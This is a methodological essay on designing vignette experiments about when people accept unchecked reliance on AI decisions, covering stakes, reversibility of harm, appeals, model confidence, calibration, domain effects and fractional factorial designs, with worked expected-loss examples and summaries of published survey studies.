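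Correcting a decision, undoing its harm and withdrawing the system can each be possible without the others. A visa applicant may win an appeal after the job they needed the visa for has gone to someone else. A rash can heal even if nobody corrects the triage category. A hospital can switch off a system the day after it contributed to a death, which may save later patients but cannot reverse that death.

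Harm can also be partly reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of reversibility for the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages. They count restoration as exact only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message therefore does not count as exact restoration, because people may already have read it. Compensation is weaker than restoration because it leaves a limited difference that the person in charge has agreed to accept.

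Classifying actions in this way takes judgment. Sufi reviewed 148 tools with the help of AI and agreed with the draft classification on only 75. In 67 of the other 73 cases, Sufi judged the tool's effects harder to reverse than the draft classification indicated. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would notice the change. Survey respondents will make such assumptions too, so a vignette should state who can undo the harm, how long that takes and what remains afterwards.

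### When a check is worth its cost

A simple calculation gives a benchmark for how stakes, reversibility and the system's confidence might combine. Let p be the probability that the AI system is right, L the loss from an error, r the share of that loss that someone can recover, and c the cost of a human check. Assume that the check catches every error. Without a check, an error occurs with probability 1 − p and leaves an unrecovered loss of L × (1 − r). On average, unchecked reliance is therefore cheaper than checking when

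(1 − p) × L × (1 − r) < c.

Suppose the system has a 95 per cent chance of being right, an error costs 10,000 pounds and a check costs 100 pounds. If none of the loss is recoverable, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 pounds, so the check is worth its cost. If 90 per cent is recoverable, the expected loss is 50 pounds and the check costs more than it saves. The two options break even when 80 per cent is recoverable.

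The value of r depends on how often errors are found and successfully challenged, as well as on how much of the loss can be recovered. If someone could recover 90 per cent of the loss but only half of all errors come to light, r is 0.45 and the expected loss is 275 pounds. The right to appeal may reduce the loss even less. If a system wrongly refuses people a benefit, a fifth of them appeal, three-quarters of those appeals succeed, and back payments make up for 80 per cent of the successful claimants' loss, then r is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.12 and the expected loss is still 440 pounds.

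Human checks are imperfect too, and a check that catches half of the errors saves only half of the expected loss. At r = 0.7, a perfect check would save 150 pounds, which is more than its cost of 100 pounds, but a check that catches half of the errors would save only 75 pounds, which is less than its cost.

Respondents may reject the whole calculation on principle. Some will hold that nobody should go to prison on the unchecked output of a program, however rare or correctable its errors are. Others may object to offsetting a caller's suffering against a nurse's time, because the nurse benefits while the caller is harmed. A cautious person may also consider a 5 per cent risk of losing 10,000 pounds worse than a certain loss of 500 pounds. The benchmark is still useful because it predicts a pattern of judgments, and researchers can use departures from that pattern to form hypotheses about what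 else people care about.

### Detecting interactions

The terms in the formula multiply, so the importance of one factor depends on the others. With p fixed at 0.95, the expected losses are as follows:

| Loss from an error | Nothing recoverable | 90 per cent recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pounds | 50 | 5 |
| 10,000 pounds | 500 | 50 |

Being able to reverse a decision saves 45 pounds when the stakes are low and 450 pounds when they are high. If a check costs 100 pounds, relying on the AI without checking fails the benchmark only when the stakes are high and none of the loss can be recovered.

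Suppose respondents follow the benchmark strictly and rate unchecked reliance 3 in the high-stakes, irreversible case and 9 in the other three. On average, irreversibility then lowers acceptance by 3 points, and so do high stakes. An analysis that simply adds the two effects would predict a rating of 7.5 for the low-stakes, irreversible case, where the true rating is 9, and 4.5 for the high-stakes, irreversible case, where it is 3. The analysis would miss that irreversibility doesn't lower respondents' ratings when stakes are low.

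Detecting such an interaction takes a large sample. If each person rates one vignette, equal numbers read each version, and ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about 780 respondents give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of half a point. Detecting a half-point difference between the effects of reversibility at high and low stakes, with the same chance of success, takes about 3,140 respondents, four times as many.

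Even a very large study might find no interaction among people who do multiply. If acceptance fell by two points whenever the expected loss grew tenfold, the four cases in the table would get ratings of 9 (for a loss of 5 pounds), 7, 7 and 5, and reversibility would add two points at both levels of stakes. Finding no interaction in ratings therefore doesn't show that people consider stakes and reversibility separately.

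### The value of an appeal

Several experiments have varied whether people can appeal against a decision. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 members of a British online panel in December 2019. Everyone chose five times between two AI-assisted systems for processing work visas. Participants then made five similar choices about parking permits, with a random half reading that officials had limited discretion over who gets one and the other half that they had a lot. The table shows how features of a system changed its chance of being chosen, in percentage points:

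| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, limited discretion | Parking, large discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 instead of 80 per cent accuracy | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| 99 instead of 80 per cent accuracy | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal instead of an appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| 75 per cent human involvement instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

In all three tasks, removing the appeal reduced a system's acceptability more than raising its accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent increased it. Appeals also mattered much more than having an official make most of the decision.

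Of the three effects of appeals, the one for visas is the smallest, though it should be the largest if people valued appeals more when more was at stake. But the researchers did not randomise the stakes, so the columns do not isolate the effect of stakes. Everybody judged visas first, and visas differ from parking permits in domain, in the other features shown and in who is affected, since respondents might need a parking permit but would hardly need a visa for their own country. A better test would stay within one domain and compare, for example, a permit for occasional visitors with one that a disabled driver needs to get to work.

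The benchmark also implies that appeals are worth more when a system makes more mistakes. In 100 decisions, appeals could correct 20 errors at 80 per cent accuracy, but only one at 99 per cent. Horvath and colleagues reported how human involvement interacted with each of the other features, but not how accuracy interacted with appeals. They randomised the two independently, so their data could be used to estimate that interaction.

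The loan experiment tested whether appeals matter more at high stakes. The 267 participants read that a bank had rejected a fictional customer's loan application. In some versions the customer could not appeal, in others the customer could object and submit new information, and in the rest a human would decide the case again. Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer, and Yurrita and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Participants still doubted that the customer had a say in the process. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the customer's say at an average of −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with an objection and −0.65 with a new human decision.

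The researchers found no sign that appeals mattered more for the home loan than for the holiday loan. In their Bayesian analysis, the results were about seven times as likely if there was no interaction between loan and appeal as if there was one. That is moderate evidence, but it comes from only about 45 people per combination of loan and appeal, and it concerns fairness rather than acceptable reliance.

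In the British welfare experiment by Dong and colleagues, by contrast, mentioning a right to appeal made no detectable difference. This may be because people who read nothing about appeals assumed that one existed, as it usually does in public administration, whereas Horvath and Yurrita and their colleagues stated outright that some systems allowed no appeal. A vignette should therefore state explicitly whether an appeal is available.

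### Dependence on the system

An institution's ability to stop using an AI system hardly matters for a single case, but it determines how many people a persistent fault will harm. If a fault causes 50 wrong decisions a month, an office that can return to manual work within a month will make at most 50, while one that needs two years will make 1,200.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied how people respond to government dependence on AI. Their 1,198 British participants each read three descriptions, about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail. In some versions humans did the work, and in others an AI system did it faster and more consistently. Other versions described the same advantages of AI but added a paragraph about a problem: the government had become dependent on the system, people could hardly challenge its decisions,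 or nobody understood how it reached them.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt people were losing control over government decisions. The average was 4.14 when humans did the work and about 4.50 when AI did it without any stated problem. It rose to 5.43 when the stated problem was dependence, 5.36 when decisions were hard to challenge and 5.43 when they were opaque. Between 66 and 71 per cent of participants who read about one of these problems wanted the state to use less AI.

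These effects are large, but irreversibility may not have caused them. The paragraph on dependence in the tax version also mentions layoffs, systematic errors that the remaining staff could not explain, and the risk of manipulation. In the bail version, the paragraph is mainly about judges who defer to risk scores and lose the ability to question them, which differs from being unable to switch the system off. The three problems produced almost the same result, so participants may have been reacting to bad news in general.

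Wuttke and colleagues showed in a pre-test that each paragraph changed the belief it targeted. To find out whether dependence itself matters, a researcher could vary a single sentence. In one version, the tax office has kept enough trained staff to return to manual processing within a month, and in the other, rebuilding the staff would take two years. A third version with an equally unpleasant but unrelated fact, such as a large budget overrun, would show how much of the reaction is to bad news of any kind.

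### Varying the reversibility of harm by itself

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to vary how much of the harm someone can undo while keeping the stakes constant. Nussberger and colleagues included the reversibility of decisions in some analyses, but only as a control variable. The gap is more pressing for AI agents because users often check an agent's work too late to prevent an irreversible mistake. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), current agents typically carry out a task from start to finish and users inspect only the final result.

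Blind participants in *Are We There Yet?* (2026) wanted an agent operating their computer to ask before acting, especially before steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting content or changing settings. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. They describe "delegation regret", which users feel when the agent goes beyond what they would have authorised, rather than when it makes an error. The tasks also differed in content, so comparing them can hardly isolate the effect of reversibility. A factorial experiment could isolate it by varying reversibility while keeping the stakes constant.

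A vignette for such an experiment could read as follows, with the two levels of reversibility in square brackets:

> An employee of a charity asks an AI agent to remove unneeded files from a shared drive. The agent selects 300 files and gives a 95 per cent probability that the charity needs none of them. If the agent is wrong, it would delete records that took two weeks to compile. The charity would notice the loss within a few days. [Deleted files stay in a recovery folder for 60 days, and any employee can restore them in a few minutes. / The drive erases deleted files at once, and nobody can restore them.] Checking the list would take an hour. The employee lets the agent delete the files without checking.

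Nobody outside the charity sees the deletion in either version, so the two differ only in whether someone can restore the files. The vignette also states that the charity would notice the loss in time, because a recovery folder is useless if nobody looks for the files. If two weeks of work is 80 hours, the expected loss is 4 hours when the files are gone for good and close to zero when they are recoverable. The one-hour check is therefore worthwhile only in the irreversible version. The researcher can add a low-stakes level in which the records took four hours to compile. The expected loss is then at most 12 minutes, so the check isn't worthwhile even if nobody can restore the files.

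Medical vignettes are harder to write because permanence is part of what makes an injury serious. Permanent deafness is a greater harm than a week of deafness, so changing one to the other also changes the stakes. The researcher can accept this and treat the result as the combined effect of duration and severity, or write two versions with the same final loss. For example, an error could cost a patient 10,000 pounds, of which the hospital later repays 9,000, or cost 1,000 pounds with no repayment. The benchmark gives the same result for both, provided that the repayment is certain and quick. If respondents consider unchecked reliance less acceptable in the version without repayment, they object to irreversibility for reasons other than the size of the loss.

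## Varying model confidence and domain

If a check costs 100 pounds and an error would cause an unrecoverable loss of 10,000 pounds, the expected-loss benchmark favours skipping the check only when the AI system is more than 99 per cent likely to be right. If an error would cost 1,000 pounds, the threshold is 90 per cent. A vignette can describe a system's reliability in several ways, but only some of them tell respondents how likely the system is to be right about the case at hand. Respondents may also interpret the stated reliability differently depending on whether the case comes from a hospital, a company or a court.

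### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Suppose a hospital tests its triage system on 1,000 callers and later establishes each caller's correct category. For 800 straightforward callers, the system gives a 95 per cent probability that its chosen category is correct, and it categorises 760 of them correctly. For the other 200, it gives a probability of 70 per cent and categorises 140 correctly. Its average accuracy is therefore 90 per cent, which is too low for the straightforward callers and too high for the others. Its confidence is the probability it gives for an individual caller, here 95 or 70 per cent.

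This system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Another system might classify every caller as this one does, and so have the same average accuracy of 90 per cent, but state a probability of 95 per cent each time. A nurse who believed that probability would expect 10 errors among the 200 difficult callers, when there are 60.

Nurses make errors too. Suppose they are right about 792 of the straightforward callers and 120 of the difficult ones. Their average accuracy of 91 per cent is slightly higher than the system's, but they are right about only 60 per cent of difficult callers. When the system's confidence is 70 per cent, that is a reason to check its category only if the check would be right more than 70 per cent of the time. A nurse who replaced the system's category with their own whenever its confidence was low would therefore make more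 mistakes.

A vignette can state each of these things separately:

| What the vignette describes | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Confidence in one case | The system gives a 70 per cent probability that this caller's category is correct. |
| Average accuracy | The system puts 90 out of 100 callers in the correct category. |
| Accuracy relative to a human | Nurses put 91 out of 100 callers in the correct category. |
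| Calibration | When the system gives a probability of 70 per cent, it is right about 70 times out of 100. |

If the vignette gives only the model's average accuracy, its calibration or its confidence in the single case, respondents will guess the other two, and may take low confidence in one case as a sign of a poor system. To isolate the effect of confidence, the researcher can state the average accuracy and the calibration in every version and change only the probability for the single caller. Choosing confidence levels by the number of errors they imply also helps, because going from 99 to 95 per cent multiplies the errors by five, whereas going from 74 to 70 per cent increases them by only about 15 per cent.

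### Percentages, counts and verbal labels

Counts are more concrete than percentages, but converting a stated confidence into a count can change its meaning. "The system is 95 per cent confident" describes only what the system displays, whereas "Of 100 callers to whom the system gives this probability, 95 are in the correct category" also implies that the system is well calibrated. A researcher comparing the two formats therefore has to mention calibration in both.

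Respondents have to decide for themselves what probability a verbal label such as "highly confident" stands for. If physicians take it to mean 98 per cent and patients take it to mean 85 per cent, their ratings will differ even if both groups would accept unchecked reliance above 95 per cent. Researchers would then mistake a difference in belief for a disagreement about what is acceptable. Labels can still be useful when real systems display them, but researchers should ask respondents afterwards what probability they had in mind.

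Vignettes can also present the same performance as a success rate or an error rate. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to imagine choosing one of three AI systems for an organisation. The more accurate systems were less transparent. Some participants read accuracy rates of 75, 85 and 95 per cent, and others read error rates of 25, 15 and 5 per cent. The wording made no detectable difference to which system they chose, but participants who read accuracy rates considered their chosen system more competent and trusted it more. Every version gave both a percentage and a count out of 100, so the experiment can't show whether either format works better.

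Wording may matter more when people decide whether to follow advice. Hunsicker and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and Song (2020) in which participants solved a problem with an AI system's help. Participants were more likely to accept its advice when told it was 80 per cent accurate than when told it had a 20 per cent error rate. Those told nothing about accuracy accepted the advice most often, perhaps because they assumed the system was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Leaving accuracy out of a vignette therefore doesn't make the vignette neutral.

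### What is known about accuracy

In the German hospital experiment *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, each of the 3,030 participants judged one vignette about diagnosis and one about treatment. The vignettes varied whether the AI made wrong decisions more often than doctors, just as often or less often. These differences in reliability explained between 7.8 and 10.5 per cent of the variation in answers about support, risk and personalised care. Whether the AI decided independently or left the decision to doctors explained at most 1.3 per cent.

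Comparing explained variation makes autonomy look less important than it was. When participants judged AI in diagnosis, independent decisions lowered support by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale. Compared with an AI that was wrong as often as doctors, one that was wrong more often lowered support by 0.78 points, and one that was wrong less often raised it by 0.70. Explained variation depends on the squares of these differences and on how many levels the researchers include. By this measure, reliability contributed almost nine times as much as autonomy. If the researchers had left out the AI that was worse than doctors, the same effects would imply that reliability contributed only about three times as much.

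Another factor in the experiment combined traceability with monitoring. In one version, doctors could trace the AI's decisions and the AI was constantly monitored. In another, doctors could not trace its decisions and nobody monitored it, which lowered support for AI in diagnosis by 0.86 points. Monitoring is a form of human control, so people may care more about control than the small effect of autonomy suggests. The vignettes also didn't specify how much more or less often the AI was wrong than doctors, so one participant may have imagined half as many errors and another only slightly fewer.

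Hswen, Rafaï and colleagues (2024), in *Does improving diagnostic accuracy increase artificial intelligence adoption?*, used numbers instead. They asked 1,017 French adults to choose between tests that predict a person's risk of developing a neurodegenerative disease within ten years. In 3,225 of the choices, one option was an AI system and the other a laboratory test of saliva. The AI used either health records alone or health records together with consumer data from mobile devices. Its sensitivity, the share of future patients it would identify, was 60, 70 or 95 per cent. The table shows how often participants chose the AI, in per cent:

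| Sensitivity of the AI | Health records only | Health records and consumer data | All choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 37 | 33 | 35 |
| 70 per cent | 44 | 26 | 32 |
| 95 per cent | 59 | 30 | 49 |

The slight drop in the AI's popularity in the last column, as its sensitivity rose from 60 to 70 per cent, is mostly an artefact of the mix of choices. The published percentages imply that the more popular AI, which used only health records, appeared in about 54 per cent of choices at the lowest sensitivity, 29 per cent at the middle one and 64 per cent at the highest. With an equal mix at every level, the overall figures would have been about 35, 35 and 45 per cent.

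Higher sensitivity clearly made a difference for the AI that used only health records, but not for the one that also used consumer data. People did choose the latter much more often when it rarely raised false alarms. Hswen and colleagues conclude that AI needs to reach 95 per cent to be widely accepted, but their data don't establish that threshold because they tested nothing between 70 and 95 per cent. Choosing the saliva test also doesn't mean a person finds the AI unacceptable.

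A highly accurate system can still leave considerable doubt about a single patient. Suppose that 7 per cent of people develop the disease, the average the researchers give for people over 65. Suppose also that a system identifies 95 per cent of those who will develop it and clears 95 per cent of those who won't. Among 1,000 people, it will flag about 67 of the 70 future patients and about 47 of the other 930. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 59 per cent chance of developing the disease. Respondents who read "95 per cent accurate" may well think that a doctor can be 95 per cent sure of the result.

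People may also hold AI to a stricter standard than humans. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) polled staff at a Danish radiology department whose new AI system for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis had misclassified its first patient. At a morning conference, they asked radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrative staff what error rate was acceptable for humans in this task, and then for AI. The answers of 44 people averaged 11.3 per cent for humans and 6.8 per cent for AI. In an earlier test, the system had an error rate of 13 per cent, while human readers had disagreed with experts in 10 to 14 per cent of cases. By these averages, the staff's standard for AI would rule out a system that performed about as well as their colleagues.

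The poll was informal, and everyone answered the question about humans first. The researchers excluded one person who would have tolerated 30 per cent errors from humans and 80 per cent from AI, treating the response as an outlier. Including that person would shrink the gap from 4.5 to about 3.3 percentage points. The staff may have had reasons for a double standard. Lenskjold and colleagues mention the fear of unknown errors, and a system that can't learn after its release will repeat a mistake with every similar patient. A vignette experiment could test the effect of unknown errors by stating whether the AI's errors resemble human ones.

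None of these three studies varied the probability that a system states for a single patient, or asked whether a doctor was right to act on it. The threshold that cardiologists gave Mahdavi and colleagues applies to single decisions, but it concerns the doctors' confidence in themselves. People may not treat model confidence as they treat average accuracy. For example, they may find it reasonable to use a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, but still object when a nurse ignores its warning that a particular answer is doubtful.

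An experiment on model confidence could independently vary the probability the system displays for the caller (80 or 95 per cent) and how often tests found it to be right when it displays that probability (also 80 or 95 per cent). Ratings will vary only with the test results if respondents go by those, and only with the displayed probability if they go by that. The vignette has to state whether the nurse knows about the tests, because people may excuse a nurse who trusted an inflated number in good faith.

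### Domain as a bundle of features

Switching from medicine to hiring or the courts changes many things at once. A medical error can injure a patient, an unfair rejection can deny an applicant a job, and a court's error can take away someone's freedom. Most people have seen a doctor and applied for a job, but fewer have stood trial. Physicians, managers and judges usually make these decisions, and respondents may trust one profession more than another. A defendant can usually appeal, while a rejected applicant may never learn the reason. If people accept less reliance on AI in court than in hospital, any of these differences could explain why.

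Even accuracy means different things in different domains. Consider a hiring version of the triage vignette:

> An AI system sorts job applicants into two categories, "interview" and "reject". It places one applicant in "reject" and gives a 95 per cent probability that this is correct. In a test, the company interviewed everyone who applied, and the system's category matched the interviewers' verdict for 90 out of 100 applicants. A recruiter rejects the applicant without reading the application.

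In hiring, "correct" means that the interviewers would have agreed, and they may be biased or wrong. In triage, the course of the illness often shows later who was right. A respondent who objects more to the recruiter than to the nurse may therefore doubt that interviewers' agreement is a good measure of correctness, rather than give accuracy less weight.

The three main ways to deal with this are to repeat the same factors in each domain, sample many cases from each domain, and measure how respondents perceive the cases.

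### Repeating the same factors in each domain

If the vignettes vary the same factors in every domain, researchers can compare how much a change, such as adding a human check, matters in each one. Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, used this design with about 3,900 people from a random sample of the German population. Each participant read four vignettes, one each about banking, jobs, prison and services for the unemployed. In each vignette, either an algorithm decided alone, a human decided after an automated recommendation, or a human decided with information from a computer program. The vignettes also varied whether the program used data from the internet and, except in the prison cases, whether the decision helped or penalised the person.

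Participants rated how fair and how acceptable it was to decide in this way. The acceptability question comes close to measuring acceptable reliance, but the two sets of answers were almost interchangeable (rank correlation 0.907). On average, participants considered a human decision based on an automated recommendation about as fair as a mainly human one, and fairer than a decision by the algorithm alone. They objected to full automation most strongly in decisions about hiring or dismissing employees and about early release from prison.

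The researchers suspect that higher stakes explain the difference between domains, but they didn't measure how serious participants thought the decisions were. The vignettes also gave no accuracy figures. If people assume that algorithms predict loan repayments accurately but assess employees inaccurately, they will object more to automated hiring even if they require the same accuracy in both domains.

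Participants also differed a great deal from one another. After accounting for the features of the cases, Kern and colleagues attributed 45 to 51 per cent of the remaining variation to differences between people that persisted across all four domains, which suggests baseline disagreement. The effect of who made the decision also varied from person to person, which shows weighting disagreement.

A factor can be hard to keep the same across domains. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) asked people whether they would rather have an algorithm or a human expert make a decision for them. Either one might leave the final say to the user and might offer a larger or a smaller benefit. In the stock market scenario, the larger benefit was an expected profit of 21 per cent and the smaller was 3 per cent. In the dating scenario, the benefits were 95 and 75 per cent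 accuracy in finding a match. About 210 people took part in each experiment.

In the stock market scenario, who had the final say explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in preferences, while profit explained 20 to 26 per cent. When the researchers repeated the experiment with one real pound to invest, who had the final say had no significant effect. In the dating scenario, it explained 13 to 15 per cent, more than accuracy did (8 to 10 per cent).

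We can't conclude from this that benefits matter less in dating, because a sevenfold profit and a better match are different kinds of benefit. The results for control are easier to compare because the researchers varied control the same way in both domains. Having the final say raised people's preference for the algorithm by 0.5 points out of 7 in the stock market scenario and by 1.7 points in the dating one. This is good evidence that how much control matters depends on the kind of decision, although the researchers recruited the two samples separately and limited the dating sample to people aged 18 to 50.

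Hunsicker and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four domains and kept the accuracy figures the same across them. People who chose a system for medicine favoured accuracy over transparency more than those who chose one for hiring, credit or criminal justice. But each domain had only one case. The medical system predicted the risk of an eye disease, and the criminal justice system selected offenders for places in a rehabilitation programme. People might have wanted more transparency from a system that recommends surgery, or from one that recommends longer sentences.

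### Sampling many cases

Testing more cases shows whether a result holds for a domain or only for one example. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) asked 197 people about ten possible uses of AI. About half judged five professional uses, in which AI would do a job such as a lawyer's. The others judged five personal uses, such as a program that suggests healthy meals. For each use, participants said whether such technology should be developed and whether they would use it.

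Of the answers, 84 per cent supported developing the personal uses and 59 per cent the professional ones. The gap between these averages was smaller than the range among the professional uses, where support was 38 per cent for an AI primary school teacher, 52 per cent for an AI lawyer, 63 per cent for an AI telemarketer and 83 per cent for AI technical support. A study of only one professional use could therefore have suggested that people reject professional AI, if it used the teacher, or that they welcome it, if it used technical support.

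This variation limits what even a very large survey can show. If the five jobs were a random sample of all professional uses, the average of 59 per cent would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, however many people took part. With 20 jobs and the same spread, the standard error would be just under 4 points. Researchers who want to generalise about a domain therefore often gain more from adding cases than respondents. They should also treat the cases as a sample in the analysis, or the results will look more precise than they are.

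Adding more cases doesn't remove a confound that all of them share. All five personal uses in the experiment by Mun and colleagues concerned health, and all five professional uses put AI in a job that people now do. When participants described what would change their minds about a professional use, about half the answers mentioned effects on society, such as job losses. The greater support for personal uses may therefore reflect concern for workers. To separate the effect of domain from these shared features, the researchers could have added personal uses unrelated to health and professional uses in which AI assists workers without replacing them.

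The domain may also affect how people reason. The researchers had an AI model classify participants' explanations as weighing costs and benefits or as appealing to a rule, for example that children need human contact. Appeals to rules were most common for the two least supported uses, the teacher (30 per cent) and the lawyer (22 per cent). Someone who objects because of a rule may not change their mind when accuracy rises from 90 to 99 per cent, so a study that varies only accuracy would not reveal the reason for their objection.

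Support for AI can vary within a single domain, as it does for military uses. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were. Three involved lethal force and three did not, and the AI's autonomy increased across the three uses in each group. In every country, the lethal uses received less support on average, and an AI system that destroys enemy units without human intervention received the least.

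Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in overall support. People who believed AI benefits society were much more supportive of its military use. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together, but it clearly lowered support for the fully autonomous lethal system. An average for "military AI" would hide this objection, because it applies mainly to one of the six uses.

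These were fixed descriptions rather than randomised vignettes, with one example for each combination of lethality and autonomy. One of the non-lethal systems recommends safe evacuation routes, which might appeal to people because it saves lives. Jungherr and colleagues found that losing human control lowered support more when the AI used lethal force. A factorial version could test whether this holds when everything else stays the same, by describing a single drone system that either jams or destroys enemy equipment with soldiers inside, and that acts either alone or after an officer approves.

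### Measuring how people see each case

Researchers can also ask respondents how serious, reversible and familiar a decision seems, how accurate they expect the AI to be, and who normally decides. Suppose respondents rate the acceptability of unchecked reliance at 6.0 in medicine and 4.5 in hiring, and expect the AI to be right 90 per cent of the time in medicine but only 70 per cent in hiring. If acceptance rises by half a point for every ten percentage points of expected accuracy, the difference in expected accuracy accounts for one point of the 1.5-point gap, and something else must account for the remaining half point.

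Official risk categories are a poor substitute for such questions. In the study by Mun and colleagues, support for personal uses fell as their risk level under the European Union's AI Act rose. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, found no such pattern for two legal uses. Their 488 German participants read about a tenant and a landlord who each consult an AI system about their rights, fail to agree, and go to court, where another AI system mediates without a human judge. Only the mediation counts as high-risk under the Act, but participants' average ratings of whether the benefits outweighed the risks, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for mediation.

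Participants' explanations differed more between mediation and advice than their ratings did. They mentioned errors by the AI most often in both cases, but the lack of a human element was the second most common concern about mediation and the third most common about advice. The researchers also asked how severe the risks were, and participants rated them 3.02 out of 5 on average. But the researchers asked this only once, about the whole story, so the answers can't show whether participants considered mediation more serious than advice. To compare the two, a study would need to ask the question after each case.

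Unlike randomised factors, measured perceptions can be influenced by the attitudes they are meant to explain. A person who dislikes the idea of an AI judge, for example, may describe the stakes as high to justify that dislike. One solution is to have a separate group rate the stakes, familiarity and expected accuracy of each case, without asking them what reliance is acceptable. Their average ratings can then help to explain the judgments in the main study. This prevents respondents from adjusting their perceptions to fit their own verdicts, but the features of the cases may still be correlated with one another.

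The three approaches work best together. A study of medicine, hiring and the courts could include eight cases from each domain, and describe each case with high or low stakes and a model confidence of 80 or 95 per cent. This gives 24 × 2 × 2 = 96 vignettes, and each respondent might judge six. Randomly varying stakes and confidence within each case shows how much they matter, and using eight cases per domain shows whether those effects hold across the domain. Ratings from the separate group help explain any gap that remains between domains. If people still object more to unchecked reliance in court than in hospital when the cases seem equally serious and the AI equally accurate, they may believe that a defendant is entitled to a human judge.

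## Building the vignettes and checking how they are read

A single template can produce every vignette for a study of stakes, reversibility, model confidence and domain. The template below describes a claim for money, because stating the stakes in pounds keeps them the same size in every domain.

> A patient asks a health insurer to refund a medical bill of [100 / 1,000 / 10,000] pounds. The insurer's AI system classifies the claim as invalid and puts the probability that this is correct at [80 / 95 / 99] per cent. In tests, the system was right about as often as its stated probabilities implied, and it classified 90 per cent of all claims correctly. If the refusal is wrong, the insurer will discover the error within a month. [It will then pay the patient in full. / The refusal is final, so the patient will never get the money.] Checking the claim would cost 30 pounds in staff time. An employee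 refuses the claim without checking it.

In the other three domains, a benefits office refuses a back payment, a bank refuses to refund a card payment that the customer denies making, and a small-claims court rejects a worker's claim for unpaid wages. Respondents rate from 0 to 10 how acceptable it is for the employee to act this way.

Three levels of stakes, two of reversibility, three of confidence and four domains give 72 vignettes. When the refusal is final, the expected loss from skipping the check ranges from 1 pound (a 1 per cent risk of losing 100 pounds) to 2,000 pounds (a 20 per cent risk of losing 10,000). This loss exceeds the 30-pound cost of a check in five of the nine combinations of stakes and confidence. When the claimant gets the money back, the check is never worth its cost, leaving aside the month's wait. By the expected-loss benchmark, checking is therefore worth its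 cost in 20 of the 72 vignettes, and researchers can see whether people's judgments differ between those vignettes and the rest.

One drawback of the template is that nobody in the vignettes dies or goes to prison. Another is that each domain has only one case, so the study can't show what people think about banks or courts in general.

### Nine sets of eight

Few people would judge 72 vignettes carefully, so the researcher divides them into nine sets of eight and gives each respondent one set at random. Each set can contain all eight combinations of domain and reversibility, each paired with a different one of the nine combinations of stakes and confidence. If each set leaves out a different combination of stakes and confidence, the nine sets can cover every vignette exactly once. Every respondent sees four final refusals and four correctable ones, with two cases from each domain.

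Kleinewiese (2022), in *New Methodical Findings on D-Efficient Factorial Survey Designs*, repeats the rule of thumb that at least five people should judge each vignette. With only one judge, the effect of the vignette would be indistinguishable from that person's quirks. Nine sets therefore need at least 45 experts. With 50 experts, each vignette gets five or six expert ratings, and 1,000 members of the public add about 111 more.

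The researcher could instead draw eight vignettes at random for each respondent. This is easier to program, but some people will see seven final refusals and one correctable one, and the researcher will learn little from their answers about how much reversibility matters to them.

### Full and fractional designs

A full design uses every vignette in the universe, as this one does. A fractional design uses only some of them, which is often unavoidable when there are many factors. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) varied eight pieces of information on the label of a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heart rhythm. Each had two levels, which gave 256 possible labels. In one of their two experiments, they used 32 of these labels, and each patient rated four.

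The danger of a fraction is aliasing. Suppose a researcher has three factors with two levels each and uses only four of the eight vignettes. Suppose also that respondents ignore the system's confidence and object only when the stakes are high and the harm is irreversible:

| Stakes | Harm | Confidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reversible | High | 9 |
| Low | Irreversible | Low | 9 |
| High | Reversible | Low | 9 |
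| High | Irreversible | High | 3 |

Although no two factors in this table are correlated, the effect of confidence is aliased with the interaction between stakes and reversibility, and no analysis of these four vignettes can separate them. The average rating is 6 when confidence is high and 9 when it is low, so the researcher would conclude that people object to confident systems, even though every respondent ignored confidence.

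Statisticians grade fractions by their "resolution". A resolution III fraction, like the one in the table, separates the average effects of single factors from each other but not from interactions between two factors. Resolution IV also separates them from those interactions, but leaves some interactions mixed with one another. Resolution V separates all of these effects. Zhu and colleagues used resolution IV, which suits a study whose main purpose is to estimate the average effect of each piece of information.

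Researchers should check the resolution of a computer-generated design themselves. Kleinewiese used widely available software to construct three fractions of 16 vignettes that were supposed to have resolution IV, but all three aliased some interactions with the effects of single factors. Separating interactions takes more vignettes. For a universe of 256 vignettes with four factors, the smallest adequate fraction Kleinewiese found had 16 vignettes at resolution III and 128 at resolution V.

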